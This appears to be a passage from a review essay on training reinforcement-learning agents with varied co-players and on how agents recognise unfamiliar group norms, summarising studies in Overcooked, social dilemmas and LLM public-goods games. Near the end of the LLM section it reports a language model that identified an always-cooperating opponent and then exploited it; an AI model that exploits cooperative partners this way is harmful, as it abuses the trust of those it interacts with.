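In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners trained with nine simple strategies, including always defecting and tit-for-tat. The table shows their results with 512 random variations on those strategies. Each player earned 4 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

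| Training | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst-case sampling | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Regret-based sampling | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Self-play only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

Worst-case sampling produced the highest average, but it kept choosing the constant defector, so the learner mostly defected and never discovered how to respond to cooperation. Two constant defectors would earn 3 each, whereas cooperation would have earned them 12 each, a regret of 9.

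The researchers also trained cooks in two Overcooked kitchens and tested them with a new population of partners. Average returns were 196 with worst-case sampling, 172 with regret-based sampling and 151 with uniform sampling, though the gap between 172 and 151 is within the margin of error, with only three training runs per method. Returns with the least suitable partner were 66, 65 and 34, in the same order. Uniform sampling optimises average returns with the training partners, yet it did worst of the three on that measure. In one kitchen, the uniformly trained cook never learned to work with at least one partner, while the other methods kept sampling difficult partners.

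Regret also takes a lot of computation to measure. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) notes that the optimal policy isn't available in practice, so researchers have to approximate regret. Villin and colleagues trained a separate policy for 10 million steps to estimate the best return in each group. They suspect these estimates were too rough, which could explain why regret-based sampling did worse than worst-case sampling in the kitchens.

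### Creating co-players by regret

Reweighting a pool can't add a norm that the pool lacks. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, use regret to create new co-players throughout training. Each cycle has three steps:

1. With the learner frozen, train a new teammate to make the learner's regret as large as possible. A third policy learns alongside it and provides an estimate of the best return.
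2. Freeze the teammate and add it to a store of all earlier ones.
3. Train the learner with teammates drawn uniformly from the store.

A teammate can create regret just by being bad at the task. Suppose teammate X earns the pair a return of 5 whatever the learner does, while teammate Y earns it 1 if the learner picks the right action and 0 otherwise. A learner that picks the wrong action has a regret of 0 with X and 1 with Y, so the method would choose Y, although X is the better partner. Wang and colleagues therefore add the best return, multiplied by a weight λ, to what the teammate maximises. X scores 5λ and Y scores 1 + λ, so the method prefers X when λ is above 0.25.

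A teammate could still behave well with its ideal partner but sabotage the game in situations that only the learner gets into, much like the handshakes in Sarkar and colleagues' work. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues measure regret and competence from all the situations that come up in training, not just from the start of an episode. In a small test game, the resulting teammate almost never sabotaged its partner, while one that maximised regret only from the start of the episode was close to certain to sabotage its partner in over a third of all situations.

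The evaluation used a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each. The last column shows a variant whose teammates minimise the learner's score rather than maximise its regret. The foraging results are percentages of food eaten, and the Overcooked results are returns.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | Minimising the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
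| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 36.3 |

Minimising the score hurt performance most in foraging and Forced Coordination, where an agent can't succeed without its partner. It worked best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. ROTATE did better with its least suitable partner than the other methods did with theirs in five of the six tasks, but in four of the kitchens that result was only 34% to 47% of the best known return.

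Although the method is built around difficult partners, it draws co-players from the store uniformly. Wang and colleagues warn that worst-case sampling could keep selecting teammates whose conventions conflict, because training can't remove the resulting regret. In a single round of Bach or Stravinsky, for example, player 1 can't do its best with both B-players and S-players. The lowest expected regret it can guarantee with both is 4/3, which it gets by playing B two thirds of the time. Without the store, the learner did worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because it forgot earlier conventions.

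In a four-player foraging game, Wang and colleagues paired two copies of the learner with two teammates that had trained together, which is a small-scale version of sampling whole groups. ROTATE scored 0.89 and CoMeDi scored 0.67.

All of ROTATE's tasks have shared rewards. In a mixed-motive game, regret also includes missed chances to exploit a co-player. With Villin and colleagues' payoffs, a learner that cooperates for three rounds with a constant cooperator earns 12 but could have earned 15, so its regret is 3. If the co-player instead plays tit-for-tat, which answers a defection by defecting in the next round, the learner's regret is only 1, because the most it could have gained was 1, by defecting in the last round. Regret-based sampling would therefore favour the more exploitable co-player and train the learner to exploit it. It would also favour groups that punish a newcomer for breaking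 their norm, if the newcomer would have earned more by complying.

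## Whether the result is adaptive or averaged behaviour

A learner that meets several norms in training may still settle on one way of playing for all of them, no matter how the training program samples co-players. This depends largely on how much more reward the learner could get by telling its co-players apart.

### What it is worth to know the norm

The earlier calculation for Bach or Stravinsky, with equal numbers of B-players and S-players, extends easily to episodes of *n* rounds.

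| Player 1's policy | With a B-player | With an S-player | Average | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play S | 0 | 2n | n | 1 | 10 |
| Always play B | 4n | 0 | 2n | 2 | 20 |
| Open with B, then match the co-player | 4n | 2(n − 1) | 3n − 1 | 2 | 29 |
| Know the norm in advance | 4n | 2n | 3n | 3 | 30 |

In a single round, player 1 can do no better than play B, because it has no time to find out the norm. Each extra round adds 1 to the conditional policy's lead over the averaged one. Player 1 loses the same amount by finding out the norm however many rounds there are, so matching always earns 1 less than knowing the norm in advance would.

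Matching has a smaller lead if one norm is rare. If nine out of ten co-players are B-players, always playing B earns 36 and matching earns 37.8. Learning algorithms estimate rewards from noisy samples, so they could easily miss this 5% improvement. Sriraman and colleagues studied a matrix game in which training partners were unevenly spread across conventions. Sampling every convention equally often raised the learner's return by up to 40%.

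Inconsistent co-players reduce the lead too. Suppose B-players choose B only 70% of the time and S-players choose it 30% of the time. Against a known S-player, playing S earns 1.4 per round and playing B earns 1.2, so recognising the co-player adds only 0.2 per round. Each choice is also weaker evidence of the co-player's type. Player 1 should keep playing B until it has seen S three more times than B, which may take most of a ten-round episode.

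### Conditions for adaptation

A conditional policy can earn more than an averaged one only if four conditions hold:

- Different co-players call for different best responses.
- Something that happens during the episode shows which kind of co-player the agent has met.
- The agent has a memory that can hold this evidence.
- Enough of the episode remains for the agent to use it.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these conditions in Overcooked. The learner's partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The learner had an extra action that assigned its partner to one of these two jobs, so the best instruction depended on the partner.

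A learner with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, earned more with unfamiliar partners than a learner without memory. It also did better than a recurrent learner trained with a single partner, and it matched partners more closely to the job they were faster at. In another test, the researchers reversed the partner's strengths halfway through the episode. Soup production recovered, and the learner moved the partner to the other job. The learner had practised for this, because similar changes occurred in about half of the training episodes for this test.

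The most informative comparison was with a learner that had no control over its partner's job. Predictions of each partner's speeds from the internal state of the learner's network were worse for this learner than for the one with control, and worse even than for the learner that had trained with only one partner. Training with many partners did little to make the learner keep track of them when it had less use for the information.

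Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which sensed only their own position, their direction and what they were holding. With unfamiliar partners, these agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with varied partners, 5.8 if they had trained with one, and 1.08 if they had no memory. The last figure is weak evidence about adaptation to partners, because a blind agent without memory also can't keep track of what is in the pot.

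Tang and colleagues found that a learner's behaviour depended on its co-player in Monster-Hunt, a game where players' interests can conflict. Two players earn 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, but a player who meets the monster alone loses 2. The learner had a recurrent network and no direct information about who its co-player was. It took part in 20.9 joint catches and ate 3.3 apples per episode with an unfamiliar co-player that sought joint hunts, compared with 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples with an unfamiliar co-player that only ate apples.

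However, an agent that changes its behaviour doesn't always earn a higher average reward. Tang and colleagues also tested an adaptive agent in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. The two players can hunt together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. Halfway through the episode, the co-player switched from cooperative to competitive, or from competitive to cooperative. The table shows the rewards in the second half.

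| Agent | Co-player becomes competitive | Co-player becomes cooperative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Specialist in cooperation | −0.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Specialist in competition | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

The adaptive agent came close to the better specialist in one case and fell between the two specialists in the other. But if both changes were equally likely, the specialist in cooperation would earn about as much, so an average score could not distinguish it from the adaptive agent.

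### When training still produces one policy

Training may not produce adaptive behaviour even when adapting would earn a higher reward. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can opt out for 0. Bob learns the true number after every round.

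If each Alice uses a different signal for each number, there are 24 possible codes. A Bob who treats all codes as equally likely and never learns from the episode does best by always opting out, which scores 0. If he instead opts out only when he can't yet decode the signal, he misses about three rounds, because the fourth signal follows by elimination, and he can expect to score about 13.

Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob as a best response to a pool of Alices and compared it with a method of their own. Their method has three steps:

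1. Group the partners in the pool according to how well they do with each other's teammates.
2. Train a specialist for each group.
3. During an episode, infer the partner's intentions from its behaviour and use the specialist for the group it resembles most.

The two approaches did about equally well with a small pool, but the single Bob fell behind as the pool grew. Ni and colleagues argue that this Bob had adopted a static compromise, which is easier to learn than several strategies and a way of choosing between them. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured Bob's scores rather than how it behaved with different Alices.

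In the most difficult Overcooked kitchen, expanding the pool from 5 to 75 partners improved both the single agent and the set of specialists, but the set of specialists improved more. The single agent apparently made less use of the variety than it could have.

### Best responses in three social dilemmas

Madhushani and colleagues looked for conditional policies in three mixed-motive games, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players move around a map and collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, they play a round. The green share of each player's collected resources is its probability of cooperating, and both players receive their expected payoffs. They then start collecting again. Each episode lasts at least 1,000 steps.

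The table shows what a player earns for each combination of moves.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the co-player defects | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability *q*, whatever the player did in earlier rounds. The payoffs then determine the best response.

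| Game | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4q | 2 | Cooperate if q is above 1/2 |
| Chicken | 2 + q | 5q | Cooperate if q is below 1/2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3q | 1 + 4q | Always defect |

In Stag Hunt, a player should do what its co-player does, and in Chicken it should do the opposite, so in both games it gains by finding out what kind of co-player it has met. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 + q more than cooperating for every value of q, so knowing this would not change the player's best action.

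For each game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four bots together with social value orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Bots with higher values collected a larger share of green resources. The researchers then froze the bots and trained a selfish learner with them, one at a time. For comparison, they trained another learner with four selfish bots.

The learner that trained with varied bots tended to choose the action with the higher payoff against each co-player. In Stag Hunt, this meant cooperating with cooperators and defecting with defectors, and in Chicken it meant the reverse. The selfish bots in Stag Hunt had all learned to defect, and the learner that trained with them always defected too. The learner that trained with selfish bots in Chicken both cooperated and defected, but its choices didn't depend on whom it was playing.

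In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every learner defected against everyone. The varied bots cooperated at different rates, but no bot's rate depended on its co-player. If half of them always cooperate and half always defect, a defector earns 5 from one half and 1 from the other, an average of 3 per round. A player that knew each bot's type in advance would also defect against both and earn the same 3. The averaged policy that training produced is therefore as good as a fully informed one. Adding bots with other fixed rates of cooperation would not change this.

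### Scores with unfamiliar co-players

The researchers tested their agents in ten scenarios from Melting Pot. Three of them use a constant cooperator, a constant defector, or one of these chosen at random. In another, the co-player cooperates for three rounds and then defects for the rest of the episode. In the remaining six, the co-player responds to the agent:

- Two co-players start by cooperating and switch permanently to defection, one after the agent's first defection and the other after its second.
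- Two play tit-for-tat, one of them with occasional unprovoked defections.
- Two begin by defecting and change to tit-for-tat if the agent defects, again one of them with occasional unprovoked defections.

The table gives average scores on the same 0 to 1 scale as the mushroom game. "Specialists" are agents trained directly on the test scenarios, one agent per scenario, so their scores show roughly how high an agent can score.

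| Agent | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to varied bots | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| Same, with earlier versions of the bots | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 |
| Best response to selfish bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 |
| Same, with earlier versions of the bots | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 |
| Selfish bots themselves | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
| Specialists | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

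Madhushani and colleagues conclude that learning a best response to varied bots sometimes improves generalisation, and they suggest that conditional policies are the reason. The Stag Hunt results support this, but the lead over the learner trained with selfish bots is only 0.020. With three training runs and no margins of error for the scores, that lead could be due to chance. In Chicken, the learner with the conditional policy scored lower than the one without it.

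They also point out that at least one kind of best response beat the selfish bots in every game, including the five-player mushroom game. However, in three of the four games the best of these agents had trained with selfish bots. This is evidence for training with frozen co-players, not for giving them varied social preferences.

Part of the paper's explanation for Stag Hunt conflicts with its own payoff matrix. The learner trained with varied bots occasionally cooperated with constant defectors. According to the paper, this did not lower its score because cooperating and defecting earn the same against a defector. In the matrix, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 2. The learner's better results with cooperative co-players must have made up for this loss.

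The researchers attribute the low score in Chicken to co-players that cooperated about 40% of the time. The learner trained with varied bots defected against these co-players more often than the other learner did. If the co-players' behaviour was fixed, this was a mistake, since cooperating would earn 2.4 per round and defecting 2.0.

Many of the test co-players were not fixed, which may also explain the result. Suppose an agent in Chicken opens by defecting and then always does the opposite of its co-player's last move. This works well with constant cooperators and constant defectors. With a tit-for-tat player, however, the agent earns 5, 0, 2 and 3 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.5 per round, when it could earn 3 per round by always cooperating. A conditional policy that suits unresponsive co-players can therefore be poorly suited to responsive ones.

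Responsive co-players also make it harder to tell whether the policies were conditional. Madhushani and colleagues plotted how often the learner cooperated with each test co-player against how often that co-player cooperated. A co-player that copies the learner will cooperate at a similar rate even if the learner ignores it. The constant cooperators and defectors provide clearer evidence because they don't react to the learner.

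The scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to explain. All the learners defected, yet those trained with selfish bots scored higher, and the researchers did not determine why. One possible explanation is that their analysis counted a learner as defecting whenever it held more red resources than green, so learners in that category could still differ in how strongly they leaned towards defection.

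### Co-players that respond to the learner

For a conditional policy to pay in the Prisoner's Dilemma, some co-players have to treat a defector differently from a cooperator. The table compares two policies over ten rounds with Madhushani and colleagues' payoffs. The first always defects. The second follows these rules:

1. Defect in round 1. If the co-player also defects, keep defecting.
2. Otherwise, cooperate in round 2 and see whether the co-player retaliates.
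3. If it doesn't, defect from then on. If it does, cooperate until round 9 and defect in round 10, but return to defecting if the co-player defects again.

| Co-player | Always defect | Test, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 48 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 31 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 14 | 12 |

The test lowers the agent's return by 2 with a constant cooperator and raises it by 17 with a tit-for-tat player. If the training pool contains only constant players, the test never raises the return. If the pool also contains one tit-for-tat player for every eight constant cooperators, it does so on average. The test is therefore worthwhile only if some co-players are responsive, however many different unresponsive ones the pool contains.

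How co-players respond to the test also matters. Against a co-player that never forgives a defection, the test earns slightly less than constant defection, and both earn far less than cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 32. A learner trained only with tit-for-tat players might learn a test that an unforgiving co-player would punish for the rest of the episode.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports a corresponding experiment. Each fixed co-player has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

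A simplified example shows why this changes the best response. Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability *a* after the learner cooperates and probability *b* after the learner defects. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 1 now and adds 2(*a* − *b*) to its expected reward in the next round, so it is worthwhile if *a* − *b* is above 1/2. If *a* and *b* are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, cooperation is the best response to one co-player in eight, and defection is the best response to the rest.

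A learner trained only with the experiment's fixed co-players did learn to adapt to them. When tested with particular strategies, it identified each one during the 100-round episode and moved to the best response. Madhushani and colleagues' learner also played the Prisoner's Dilemma with varied co-players and had a network with memory, but it had no reason to treat those co-players differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore, training with varied co-players produces adaptive behaviour only if some of them respond to what the learner does.

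### Following a norm or steering a co-player

Responsive co-players also matter in coordination games. Suppose the pool in Bach or Stravinsky also contains copiers, which open with S and then repeat player 1's last move. If player 1 starts matching in the second round, as in the earlier example, it never coordinates with a copier. If it plays B twice before matching, it earns 36 with a copier, 16 with an S-player and still 40 with a B-player. Waiting one more round lowers its payoff by 2 with S-players and raises it by 36 with copiers.

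Sriraman and colleagues trained agents for situations of this kind. Some partners in their pool follow a single convention, and others can adapt to several, but not to all. The learner should therefore try to establish the most rewarding convention before settling for the partner's current one. The table shows average returns, as a percentage of the maximum, in versions of three tasks where every convention has a different value.

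| Task | Partners | Fictitious Co-Play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| | Adaptive | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| | Adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object together | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| | Adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The advantage was much larger with adaptive partners. In the building task, agents trained by other methods often deadlocked with these partners because each waited for the other to commit. In the matching task, ConventionPlay had a small loss with fixed partners because it kept testing them for three to six steps, while most of the other methods adopted the partner's convention within three.

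These tasks have shared rewards, so both players benefit when the learner steers its partner to a better convention. In a mixed-motive game, an agent with the same skill may steer others towards the norm it prefers. If player 2 learned to insist on S for two rounds before matching, it and player 1 would miss each other twice and then swap concerts for the rest of the episode. Training with responsive co-players can therefore produce a conditional policy that is slower to follow a group's norm.

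### Tests of language models

Most language models did not learn to play these games by training with a known pool of co-players, so researchers can only infer from the models' behaviour whether they adapt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models play with scripted partners, for which the exact best response could be calculated.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units each. The best response depends on what the five partners do:

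- If they always give 0, the group can't reach the target, so the model should give nothing.
- If they always give 4, they reach the target without the model, so it should again give nothing.
- If they always give 2, they contribute 100 in total. The model can pay the missing 20 and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and keep an average of 40(1 − p). Paying is better if *p* is above 1/2.

Huynh and colleagues also used partners that copied the group's average. The best response to these partners is the same as the best response to partners that always give 2. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimum was to pay an equal share.

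A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted might reasonably contribute at first while it learns how they behave. Contributions after the outcome is certain are harder to justify, because they can't help anyone. The table compares these late contributions with each model's success when it played with five copies of itself.

| Model | Self-play games that reached the target | Units wasted with partners that give 0 | Units wasted with partners that give 4 |
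|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every self-play game, but only Gemini stopped paying when further payments were useless. Arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the waste, since the models had to work out the pool's total themselves.

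The models changed their contributions in response to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, risk would have explained half. Qwen, for instance, gave more when its partners gave nothing.

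A fixed habit can also make a group fragile. Gemini agents almost always paid exactly 2 per round, which is enough to reach the target if everyone does the same. Qwen agents usually paid nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model that did identify its co-player. The model played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one of five fixed strategies, without knowing how long the game would last. In an example from round 14, the opponent was one that always cooperated. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimated how strongly it believed it was facing this strategy and how likely it was to defect. Its probability of defecting rose sharply once it had identified the opponent. The model's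 policy in that game was conditional, but it used what it had learned to exploit a cooperative player.

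## What lets an agent recognise an unfamiliar norm

In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that can predict its co-player's responses knows enough to choose its own best moves. A newcomer to a group also needs to know how the members would react to behaviour that none of them normally shows.

### What a newcomer can observe

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe how an observer could work out a group's unwritten rules. The group presumably allows something if people often do it and nobody punishes it, and forbids something if people punish it or avoid it even though it would benefit them. The observer can also ask, which helps because a group's norms sometimes differ from what its members do.

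Ordinary behaviour may not be enough to distinguish a norm from a habit. The two HarvestPatch groups described earlier both spare the last apples, but only one punishes anyone who eats them. A newcomer could watch agents spare thousands of apples without learning anything about which group it has joined. Suppose an agent that eats a last apple gets zapped 80% of the time in the group with the norm and 5% of the time in the other, where agents zap for unrelated reasons. Seeing this happen once would raise the newcomer's probability that the group has the norm from 50% to 94%.

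*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An observer could predict all of this behaviour and still mistake it for inefficiency. The best evidence that these are norms is that the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked for it.

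Important rules may come up too rarely for a newcomer to see anyone enforce them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that "silly rules", whose violation harms nobody directly, help people find out whether a group punishes violations at all. In their simulations, groups with many silly rules that put little burden on members were more likely to survive when members wrongly suspected that enforcement had declined, and they broke up faster when it really had. But the simulated agents knew all the rules from the start and were unsure only how many members would punish violations. A newcomer can therefore learn from a silly rule that a group enforces its norms without learning what the other norms are.

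Silly rules may also give learning agents useful practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) trained agents in a foraging game with a taboo on poisonous berries (*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*). Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made the agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably.

### A classifier trained on public sanctions

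The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues learn directly from sanctions, in four steps:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping as approval. All agents receive all the records.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on these records to predict, from a single image, whether the group would disapprove.
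3. If an agent zaps someone when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50% or more, it earns a bonus α. If it zaps when the probability is lower, it pays a penalty β. Not zapping earns nothing.
4. The agent's policy receives the classifier's verdict as an input and learns to maximise the game's reward plus this bonus.

Agents earn the bonus for punishing as the group does, not for complying with the norm. They learn to comply to avoid being zapped. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps.

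A single image is enough only because the games make recent behaviour visible. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game with 16 agents and red, green and blue berries, agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat. Half of the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The other game, a version of Cleanup, has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow best if everyone clears the same kind. Both games are bargaining problems as well as social dilemmas, since agents have to agree on a goal and also do their share of the work.

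Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents that had classifiers with agents that used a standard learning algorithm, in 20 training runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game. The agents with classifiers earned more in both games. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average. The number of zaps hardly changed in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement came from better-directed punishment rather than less punishment. Some groups settled on blue, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

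The researchers also altered parts of the design in the pollution game.

| Change | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout training | Rises early, then falls quickly |
| Agents learn only from sanctions they observe themselves | Better than the standard algorithm, worse than the full design |
| α and β are equal | Slightly worse than the full design |

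In the full design, the classifier stops learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. This helps, possibly because once agents stop breaking a norm, a classifier that keeps learning gets no new examples of violations and may lose its ability to recognise them.

Vinitsky and colleagues did not test whether an agent could join a group with a different norm. All the agents trained together from scratch, so each classifier learned a norm that its own group was still forming. The design might even hinder a newcomer. An agent with a frozen classifier would keep judging a new group by its old group's norm. It would also still earn a bonus for punishing violations of that old norm, because the bonus depends on its own classifier's output.

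Diverse training could address this if the classifier also received a record of the group's recent sanctions and trained on many groups with different norms. It could then learn to infer a group's norm from its sanctions instead of memorising one norm. A public record of sanctions could also replace some of the variety in training, because it can show which behaviour is forbidden even if no training group had the same norm. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could similarly adapt to local customs by consulting a shared database of when drivers honk at each other.

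### A small sample of a group's behaviour

Sometimes a developer can observe a group before training an agent to join it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use such observations to steer self-play towards the group's convention. Each agent *i* maximises

E[ total reward ] + λ · Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

The sum is over observed pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a group member took in it. The second term is larger when the agent's policy makes those actions more likely, and λ sets the term's weight. The agents learn to play well through self-play, and the observations influence which convention they settle on.

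A theorem explains why a few observations can be enough. It assumes that learning always converges and that each player has more reason to follow a convention the more consistently the other follows it. If the players first copy the observed actions and then learn as usual, every starting point that would have led to the convention still does, and with the right observations, some others do too.

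The observations should affect only the start of learning, or lose influence over time. Imagine five players who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If one of them must always choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ, the weight on the observations, at 1 throughout training but saw no sign of this problem.

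They tested the method in three games:

- In a traffic game, ten drivers crossed a grid and lost 5 points for hitting each other. Some training runs learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two per driver, were enough for a new agent to learn the group's side of the road. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a good driver.
- In a communication game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. With relatively few observations, listeners learned to understand an existing speaker. Imitation alone was enough to train speakers but failed badly for listeners.
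- In Stag Hunt, two players earned 5 each for catching a stag together and 1 for collecting a plant. Ordinary training never led to joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, agents often learned to hunt, and they earned almost as much as two hunters that had trained together.

The Stag Hunt result is the most important of these for diverse training, because a population of ordinary self-play agents would have contained no hunters. A small sample can provide a convention that the population lacks. Cornelisse and colleagues' 30 minutes of human driving data served a similar purpose.

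The method is limited as a way to recognise norms because its agents have no reason to deviate from cooperation and it assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) notes that the method also needs paired data, so a developer must know both the situation and the action taken in it. A small sample may miss sanctions. If one action in a hundred is a response to a violation, 20 random observations have only an 18% chance of including at least one such response.

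Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that training against a mixture of policies makes an agent more robust but doesn't solve the problem of incompatible conventions. This is true of their own agents, which respond only to what they currently see. A driving agent with a memory could watch which side of the road others use and then follow them. Diverse training could therefore replace a sample of the group's behaviour when nobody can observe the group in advance, provided the agent has a memory and its training includes both conventions. It could also prepare the agent for drivers who follow the convention imperfectly. Developers who know which group the agent will join can use a sample instead of diverse training, but they have to retrain the agent for each new convention.

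### A model of each co-player

Other designs help an agent adapt during an episode by modelling its co-players individually. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, call theirs MRDG. It combines a diverse pool with an explicit model of each co-player:

1. In training, the program draws co-players at random from a pool of stored policies.
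2. The agent keeps a memory of what each co-player saw and did. A separate network translates the co-players' observations into the learner's point of view.
3. At each step, the agent looks up how each co-player acted in the situations most similar to its own, and takes the most common action as its prediction.
4. A second network, called a hypernetwork, uses these predictions to generate part of the learner's policy network. The policy can therefore change during an episode while the hypernetwork's own weights stay fixed.

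Wang, Jin and colleagues trained the agent in six Melting Pot games and tested it with unfamiliar co-players in one scenario per game. It had the highest average score in all six. In Clean Up, for example, it scored 233, compared with 152 for RPM, a method that trains with a pool of past policies but doesn't model co-players explicitly.

The table shows how much the pool and the co-player model each contributed.

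| Method | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| MRDG without the diverse pool | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| MRDG without the hypernetwork | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| RPM | 13.7 | 9.8 |

In Stag Hunt, RPM scored almost as high as the full MRDG method, and the difference was within the margin of error. MRDG scored only about half as much without its diverse pool. The co-player model thus added little to diverse training in this game and could not replace it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MRDG did clearly better with both the diverse pool and the co-player model. The comparison with RPM is rough, though, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

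Even a good model of each co-player can miss the group's norm. If the learner is about to do something that no member has done, the memory can only return the closest ordinary situation, which may not show how the group would respond. In the problem Wang, Jin and colleagues define, co-players also follow a fixed scheme whatever the learner does, so they cannot punish its violations. Training with groups that do punish violations could provide the missing evidence, but the agent would have to store what happened after each action as well as the action itself.

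### A model of the shared rule

An agent can recognise an unfamiliar norm by assuming that the group has common rules and combining evidence from all its members. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed agents that do this in an adapted Melting Pot environment. The agents start with a list of possible rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory" or "clean the river when it gets too dirty". They use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one as they watch the others.

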